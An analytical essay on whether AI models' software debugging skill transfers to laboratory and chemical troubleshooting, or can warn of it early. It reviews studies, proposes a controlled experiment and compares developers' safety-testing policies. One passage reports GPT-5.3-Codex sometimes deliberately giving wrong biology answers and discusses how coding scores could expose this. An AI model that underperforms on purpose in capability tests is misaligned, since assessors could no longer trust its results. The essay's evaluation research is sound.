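Some evidence from chemistry suggests that reasoning skill does not transfer broadly. DeepSeek-R1 got much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on maths and short programs. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested it on chemistry problems, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula. On many types of task, it got fewer than 1% right. They also trained ether0, a much smaller model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 chemistry problems. It designed molecules better than leading general models and human experts did.

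Part of R1's difficulty may have been the notation, because answers had to give molecules as strings of characters that follow strict rules. A model could arrive at the right molecule and still write it incorrectly. Some of the problems involve predicting the product of a reaction or finding a way to make a molecule, but none involves troubleshooting a failed reaction. So Narayanan and colleagues show that training on chemistry can succeed where training on maths and code wasn't enough, but we don't know whether ether0 would be any better at fixing a low yield.

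### A controller for data analysis meets faulty protocols

*Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the laboratory question. It describes a controller for AI agents that work on biological problems. At up to 13 points in a run, a small, fast model answers a multiple-choice question, such as what type of error a failed command produced. If the small model's confidence is high enough, the controller sends the agent a prewritten message, which may name a file or quantity to check but never gives the answer to the biological problem.

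Hou and colleagues designed these questions for data analysis, then tried the controller on the 125 protocol questions from LABBench2, where the agent must explain why an experiment failed and how to fix it. When a local model called LAYA made the decisions, the agent took about 10% fewer steps, but its score changed by less than one point.

Hou and colleagues then wrote a set of questions for laboratory work. One is which of ten laboratory fields the protocol belongs to. Three others are about the agent's answer: whether it names one specific change, whether the step it cites matches the protocol, and whether the change would explain and fix the symptom. On synthetic protocols, LAYA picked the right field, but its judgements of the answers were reversed. For example, it rated a vague answer as more specific than a specific one. They therefore had LAYA abstain from these three questions.

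The version of LAYA that judged the answers backwards was a public model that Hou and colleagues hadn't yet trained, so its apparent failure to transfer from data analysis to the laboratory doesn't test whether training on one carries over to the other. It was also poor at the original task, naming the right type of error only 16% of the time. The result does show that a model can recognise a field without being able to judge a diagnosis in it.

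Later training helped with some decisions. After training on synthetic analysis tasks and protocols, one version correctly classified 41% of the errors in a set of real runs, up from 17%. But these errors came from failed commands, and the test for adopting a new version leaves out the three questions about laboratory answers.

Even without those three judgements, the laboratory version of the controller raised the agent's score by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 10.8). The gain must have come from its other features, such as suggesting relevant laboratory guides and reminding the agent how to open the protocol file. Hou and colleagues had tuned this version on half of the questions. On the other half, the gain was 5.5 points and the confidence interval included zero.

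### What the wrong answers had in common

The agent's mistakes give a better idea of what debugging practice might improve. On the 62 questions used for tuning, it gave 1,060 graded answers over repeated runs and got 780 right. Of the 280 wrong answers, 191 came from 14 questions. The agent got those 14 wrong about 80% of the time, and the other 48 about 11%. Random slips would be spread more evenly, so the agent probably lacked particular facts or kept misreading the same evidence. Some answer keys could also be wrong.

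In most wrong answers, the agent blamed a step or setting that stood out but was standard, placed the fault at the wrong step, or made only partial use of the protocol's controls. In others, another unusual detail distracted it, or it found the changed setting but reset it to the wrong value. It also sometimes overlooked a missing or substituted reagent, or relied on an altered reference figure. Hou and colleagues don't say how common each type of error was.

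Debugging practice might teach a model to use all the controls before settling on a cause. Ignoring some of the controls is a weakness similar to that of agents that investigate failing computer systems and leave some of the telemetry unexamined. Debugging practice wouldn't teach the model that a setting is standard or what its original value was.

In one version of the experiment, the controller told the agent to recheck its answer whenever there was something to check, and the average score didn't change, with a margin of about six points either way. The agent could only reread the protocol, whereas a coding agent can run a test. The checking habits that Mehta and colleagues and Ritchie and colleagues describe may therefore help much less with written laboratory questions than in a real laboratory.

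### Error detection inside a model

Training a model to find faults in code could also help it find faults in laboratory protocols if it uses the same internal mechanism for both. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code. It responded to misspelled names, division by zero and other mistakes in several programming languages, but not to similar misspellings in ordinary English. When the researchers strengthened the feature while the model processed correct code, the model predicted an error message.

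The feature therefore responds to errors in more than one programming language, but not to every kind of mistake. Because it is a single feature in an old model, it is weak evidence about whether current models use shared mechanisms to diagnose a faulty function and a failed PCR.

Researchers could test whether a model uses the same internal process to find faults in code and in laboratory protocols. They would first find the pattern of activity in the model that best separates faulty functions from correct ones, then check whether it also separates faulty protocols from correct ones. Even if it does, the pattern may only reflect that faulty text is unusual. The researchers would therefore also need to suppress the pattern and see whether the model gets worse at finding faults in both fields while still answering ordinary questions equally well.

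### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a model on debugging and then tested it on laboratory troubleshooting. Comparing released coding models with general models can't show whether debugging training transfers, because the models differ in too many other ways. A better experiment would train several copies of one open model that already solves a fair share of the tasks in each field.

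| Copy | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Repair functions with one planted fault | Measures the effect of practice at finding faults |
| Writing | Write the same functions from a description | Accounts for the effect of ordinary coding practice |
| Laboratory | Find planted faults in protocols on other topics | Shows how much direct practice can raise laboratory scores |
| Untrained | None | Gives the starting level |

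The copy trained to debug and the copy trained to write code would practise on the same 2,000 functions, with the same hidden tests and amount of computation. The debugging copy could pass the tests without finding the bug by rewriting the whole function, so it should earn credit only if it also identifies the faulty line.

The training tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. The method that Mehta and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing when all of them get the same score. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and earns either full credit or none, this happens to a group of $G$ attempts with probability

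$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

If attempts are grouped in eights, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would learn nothing from 66% of the groups, compared with fewer than 1% for a model that succeeds half the time. Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, makes hard tasks more useful for training.

For the laboratory questions, researchers could adapt the method Hou and colleagues used for their synthetic protocols. Language models wrote 154 protocols, each with four to six possible faults. Every fault came with the result a researcher would see and the correction. A program checked that the faulty and correct versions differed in exactly one line. Hou and colleagues kept each topic entirely in either the training set or a test set, and rejected any protocol that shared a title or eight consecutive words with the benchmark questions or answers.

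These checks don't establish that the changed line would cause the described result, so someone should carry out a sample of the faulty procedures. Suitable harmless topics include copying strawberry DNA, growing baker's yeast in sugar solution, separating food dyes by chromatography, measuring the acid in vinegar and making a fruity ester. Each planted fault would be the basis for a troubleshooting question and a factual question that requires the same knowledge. For a PCR with a five-second copying step, the model would have to explain the empty gel and, in a separate question, give the time the enzyme needs.

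Some questions should also describe a correct protocol with a normal result, where the right answer is that nothing went wrong. Otherwise a model could raise its score by reporting faults more often. In a second version of the test, the model could request up to three further observations, such as the result of a control, from a list the researchers had prepared. If training on debugging teaches a model how to choose diagnostic tests, it should help more in this version.

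Let $D$ be the debugging copy's score and $W$ the writing copy's score. The main result is

$$\Delta = (D_{\text{fault}} - W_{\text{fault}}) - (D_{\text{fact}} - W_{\text{fact}})$$

If the debugging copy scores 56% on the troubleshooting questions and 61% on the factual questions, and the writing copy scores 50% and 60%, $\Delta$ is 5 points. A positive $\Delta$ would mean that debugging practice improved troubleshooting beyond any general improvement in the model.

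The test would need to be large. If the copies answer about half of the questions correctly, and two copies' results on the same question correlate at 0.6, then the standard error of $\Delta$ with $n$ questions of each type is about $\sqrt{0.4/n}$. With 1,000 questions of each type, it is two points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5.6 points. Detecting an effect as small as the 2.8-point maths gain in SWE-RL would take about 4,000 questions of each type. Questions about the same protocol aren't fully independent, so the test would need somewhat more questions than these estimates.

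The researchers should also repeat each kind of training at least five times from different random starting points, since one lucky run could look like transfer. They should report biology and chemistry results separately, because debugging practice might help with one and not the other.

The laboratory copy makes the size of any effect easier to interpret. If direct practice raises troubleshooting scores by 20 points, and debugging practice raises them by five points more than code-writing practice does, then debugging provides about a quarter of the benefit of direct practice. If even direct practice doesn't raise the scores, a lack of improvement from debugging would be weak evidence about transfer, because the test may not detect any learning. Giving the laboratory copy the software tests would also show whether transfer runs the other way, from laboratory work to software.

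## Whether software debugging can give early warning of laboratory and chemical skill

Software scores could warn of laboratory skill even if practice at debugging teaches a model nothing about laboratories. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing one cares about, and it doesn't have to cause the later change. The argument for using software debugging in this way has four premises:

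1. Software skill is cheap to measure.
2. It rises together with laboratory and chemical skill.
3. It rises first.
4. Both of these patterns will hold for new models.

If all four are true, an assessor could follow software scores and start expensive laboratory tests only when those scores reach a certain level.

### What each test costs

A program can create and score debugging tasks, so testing another model takes little more than its running time. Experiments with people can take far more time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices could each attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Full attendance would have taken almost 24,000 hours.

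Most laboratory scores for AI models come from written questions, though, which are also easy to run. Language models grade AISI's troubleshooting questions, and a model can answer one much faster than it can finish an hour-long coding task. Good laboratory questions take a lot of work to write, but so do good software tasks, such as FrontierCode's, which took 40 hours each. Getting a software score therefore takes much less effort than running a physical trial, but probably very little less than running a written laboratory test.

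A better reason to use software scores is that they are easier to get and harder to distort. Anyone can run a public coding benchmark on a new model, while AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Models refuse some biology questions but are unlikely to refuse to fix a bug. If a model deliberately gives wrong biology answers, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did, its coding score may still be high, and the gap would be a reason to check whether its laboratory score is misleading. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lets assessors respond to such behaviour by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do, and a coding score could help them choose that limit.

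### Missed warnings and false alarms

For want of a published correlation between debugging and laboratory troubleshooting, the following example borrows 0.68, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories. It is a rank correlation, but suppose that it also describes a straight-line relation. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in predicting one from the other is

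$$\sqrt{1 - 0.68^2} \approx 0.73$$

Without any coding score the error would be 1, so knowing the score removes only about a quarter of it.

Suppose models average 50% on a coding test and 40% on a laboratory test, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. Human experts score 50% on the laboratory test. An assessor runs the laboratory test only on models that score above 60% on the coding test.

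A model that scores 55% in coding doesn't trigger the test. Its predicted laboratory score is about 43%, with an error of about 7 points, so there is an 18% chance that it outscores the experts and the assessor misses a warning. A model that scores 65% does trigger the test, but its predicted laboratory score is only 50%, so the chance of a false alarm is almost one in two.

If both scores follow a bell curve, about 16 models in 100 pass the coding limit and about 16 outscore the experts, but only eight do both. An assessor relying on the coding score would therefore miss half of the models that outscore the experts. Lowering the limit to 50% would catch about 14 of the 16, but the assessor would then have to test half of all models.

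The right limit depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. If overlooking a capable model causes a loss of $M$ and an unnecessary test costs $C$, the test is worth running whenever the chance that the model outscores the experts is above $C/M$. If $M$ is 50 times $C$, the assessor should test any model with a chance above 2%, which in this example means any model that scores above about 43% in coding. That is 77% of all models, so screening by coding score would avoid few tests. It would avoid more if the test were a physical trial, but a written laboratory test would probably be a better way to choose models for that.

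Part of the 0.68 must come from the shared trend over time. That trend helps with prediction, but a model's release date also captures it and is easy to look up. If the correlation left after removing the trend is 0.21, as in the earlier example, adding a model's coding score to its release date would reduce the prediction error by only about 2%.

### Which skill came first

AISI has tested models in both fields since November 2023, and its dates don't show software in the lead.

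| Period | Software | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Best models complete under 5% of hour-long tasks | – |
| Mid-2024 | – | First model outscores experts on written troubleshooting |
| Late 2024 | – | First models write protocols that graders judge feasible |
| Mid-2025 | Best models complete over 40% of hour-long tasks | First models outscore experts on troubleshooting with images |

Taken at face value, these dates suggest that an assessor who waited for models to become good at hour-long software tasks would have noticed their skill at written laboratory troubleshooting about a year late.

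However, AISI measures laboratory and software skill differently. It compares models' answers to laboratory questions with those of human experts, who scored below 50% in both fields. For software, it reports the share of tasks that models complete, grouped by how long an expert would need. An expert given enough time would presumably complete most of these tasks. By that standard, the best models were still well behind software experts in mid-2025, though this is partly because the software tasks were easier for experts than the laboratory questions.

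The tasks probably also differ in length. AISI doesn't say how long its laboratory questions take, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on tests such as VCT. Software tasks of that length would be a fairer comparison. AISI estimates that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete doubles about every eight months. If the same rate applies to software, models reached 40% on quarter-hour tasks in early 2024 and on half-hour tasks in late 2024. The mid-2024 date for written laboratory troubleshooting falls between the two. AISI considers eight months an upper limit, and a shorter doubling time would make both software dates later, so it would be more likely that laboratory skill came first.

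The software dates also depend on the program around the model. AISI found that the best agent programs raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a basic one in late 2024. A better program might therefore have made the software date months earlier without any change in the model.

These adjustments are rough, but none of them gives software a clear lead over written troubleshooting. The best reply is that written troubleshooting is the wrong target, and software may still lead for laboratory work that a model does by itself. Running a robotic laboratory requires long sequences of actions, recovery from errors and, usually, code to control the equipment. LabApprentice, the system that poured liquids with a robot arm, used a coding agent as its model. Published examples of such work date mostly from 2026, after models had become fairly reliable at hour-long software tasks. In OpenAI's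 chemistry project, people still made many of the decisions.

Software skill is more a prerequisite for laboratory and chemical skill than a warning sign of it. A model that can't complete a two-hour coding task is unlikely to manage a two-day experiment without help, so a low software score is reassuring. A model with a high score still faces other obstacles, such as poor sensors and gaps in its knowledge. AISI's tests of plasmid design, which involves planning a small ring of DNA, show how large the remaining obstacles can be. By late 2025, models could find the right sequences in online databases, even without being told which ones they needed, but they often failed to join them in the right order.

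Software debugging tests could still be useful to OpenAI, whose highest threshold for biology includes a model that, once connected to equipment, could make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help. A long software task is probably a better early test of that ability than of the ability to advise a person.

### From a written answer to a finished experiment

Written advice doesn't always lead to success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave 77 novices access to leading models from mid-2025 and the internet, and another 76 access to the internet only. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about small effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25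 to 2.6.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

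On written and computer-based biology problems, by contrast, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that used models from about the same period. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. In the laboratory trial, the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

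AISI is more optimistic, reporting that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Unlike AISI, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success, but their estimate covered only the cell task and was too imprecise to rule one out. Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so they may help more than either study suggests.

For early warning, the difficulty is that a software score predicts a laboratory score, which in turn only partly predicts what happens at the bench. Suppose that software and written laboratory scores correlate at 0.68, and written scores and practical results at 0.5. If a software score contains no other information about practical results, its correlation with them is

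$$0.68 \times 0.5 = 0.34$$

The prediction error is then 0.94 standard deviations, which is hardly better than having no software score. The 0.5 is illustrative, because nobody has tested enough models in physical trials to measure the real value.

### Models that break the pattern

An indicator that worked for past models can fail when developers change how they train new ones. Someone who tracked only coding scores would have missed GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain from biology training. They would also have got a false alarm from GPT-5.3-Codex, which improved at command-line work but not at laboratory troubleshooting.

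Small specialist models are even easier to miss, because the chemistry training behind a model like ether0 would not have raised its software scores. Epoch AI similarly warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index of general capability despite being very capable in their field.

Safety work can also weaken the link between debugging skill and laboratory or chemical skill. AISI mentions early evidence that removing certain sources from a model's training data can keep it from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones. If that works well, a model could be excellent at debugging and still know little about the topics that worry assessors, so its coding score would exaggerate the risk. Developers can also train models for particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among models with downloadable weights.

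A defender of the indicator could answer that assessors usually know more about a model than its coding score. If a developer has trained a model on protocols or reaction data, the assessor can test it in those fields whatever its score. The indicator would then only have to work for general models and coding specialists. Refitting the relation between coding scores and laboratory and chemical skill after every major release would also help, since a correlation from 2024 may fit the models of 2026 poorly.

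Researchers could test the indicator on past data by fitting the relation between software and laboratory scores on models released before, say, January 2026, then predicting the laboratory scores of later models and counting the missed warnings and false alarms. To be worth using, the coding score would have to predict laboratory scores better than release date alone does. It should also predict them better than an earlier or easier laboratory test. AISI's written questions, for example, gave about a year's warning of troubleshooting with images.

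### What developers do now

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all test some models for dangerous biological or chemical skills, but they differ in how they decide when to test.

| Developer | What leads to an assessment | Role of general or coding scores | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular risk reports, and an extra analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" | Overall capability affects whether the extra analysis is necessary | Shares thresholds with biology |
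| Google | First outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions that have changed enough | General benchmarks help show whether a version has changed enough | Shares a category with biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Meta, for Code World Model | Planned release of the model's weights | Strong coding is a reason to run cybersecurity tests | Shares a category with biology, with a focus on biological agents |
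| OpenAI | Any release that could plausibly reach a threshold its safeguards don't yet cover | An unexpectedly large gain brings a minor update into scope | Biology tests stand in for both fields |

Google's procedure comes closest to using a general score as a trigger. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new version of a model gets a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier argument that its risks are acceptable. Assessors judge how much a version has changed by its origin, size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run a short version of the tests for specific dangers. The framework allows the same check for models that aren't at the frontier, where a quick filter could save the most work. Checking a model's origin should help catch specialized models that a general score would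 miss.

Google also uses the term "early warning evaluations", but these test the dangerous skills themselves. They give warning because Google sets an alert level low enough that a model shouldn't reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the alert level. In April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, since updated) describes these as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

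Safety margins of this kind are hard to set. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that its tests in one field weren't explicitly designed for this. Anthropic couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Forecasting from software to chemistry should be harder than this forecast within a single field.

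The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), doesn't set a numerical test for "significantly more capable". The judgement can lead to less assessment work as well as more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens its summary of the risk tests by noting that the model isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Relying on this comparison is reasonable for two general models from the same developer, whose strengths are likely to be similar, but it would be riskier for a model with extra training in chemistry.

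Under the policy, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research for now, although it also worries about AI that could automate research in other fields, including energy, robotics and weapons. It says AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI and is easier to assess. The case for watching software rests partly on the same two premises, since a field that suits AI should advance early. Anthropic also chose AI research because automating it could speed up progress in all the other fields, a reason that doesn't apply to debugging.

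Meta tested its model on biology separately instead of treating coding skill as a substitute for laboratory tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* links strong coding skill to possible cyberattacks. Meta then judged whether the model added to the risk from models that people could already download. This comparison works even if nobody knows how coding and biology skills are related, but it requires reliable biology scores for the other models too.

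None of these procedures uses a coding score to decide whether a model needs laboratory or chemical tests. For the leading models, a warning from coding scores would also come too late for the lower thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. Early warning is therefore more useful for higher thresholds, and for smaller developers whose models are still below the lower ones.

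### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI already uses biology tests as a stand-in for chemistry tests. Its framework puts biological and chemical capabilities in one category and relies on biology tests to decide whether a model has reached the category's thresholds. According to a footnote, OpenAI prioritizes biology tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, but it will build safeguards against both. The policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) says it is still the foundation of its approach.

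Anthropic does something similar in part of its testing of Mythos 5.1. Its human-run tests cover biological and chemical risks, but its automated risk tests cover only biology. The system card reports an organic chemistry test elsewhere, among the model's useful abilities.

The main argument for this arrangement is that a warning in biology triggers safeguards in both fields. If models usually become dangerous in biology first, chemistry gets its safeguards early, and the main drawback is that the model refuses some harmless chemistry questions. Models did outscore AISI's biologists first, but this is weak evidence for that order because the biologists' score was lower. The arrangement also lets a small team of specialists concentrate on the field where a mistake would be worse.

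Early warning fails if chemical skill improves first. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that a single alarm for biology and chemistry could miss a rise in chemical skill if it is based on biology, because the two fields use different materials and production methods. It links this criticism to a March 2026 report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on those weapons. But the outside criticism it cites dates from November 2025, before the report came out, so that criticism is weak evidence of the organisation's view.

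Test results are stronger evidence against using a test in one field to stand in for a test in another. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's biology training helped much less in medicinal chemistry than on TroubleshootingBench, so a large gain in biology can come with a small gain in chemistry. The reverse could happen with a chemistry specialist like ether0, which might look harmless on a biology test. Existing chemical tests may not fill this gap. The ones the commentary lists mostly measure what a model knows and whether it refuses, so a model could pass or fail them without having to explain why a reaction gave little product.

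Still, biology is probably a better stand-in for chemistry than software is, because biology and chemistry share laboratory methods and the same slow feedback. OpenAI could check how well biology scores predict chemistry scores through the occasional in-depth studies that its framework allows for validating automated tests. One such study could give matched sets of harmless biology and chemistry problems to several models, including at least one with extra training in chemistry. If that model's chemistry score were far above what its biology score predicted, OpenAI would need a separate chemistry test for models of that type.
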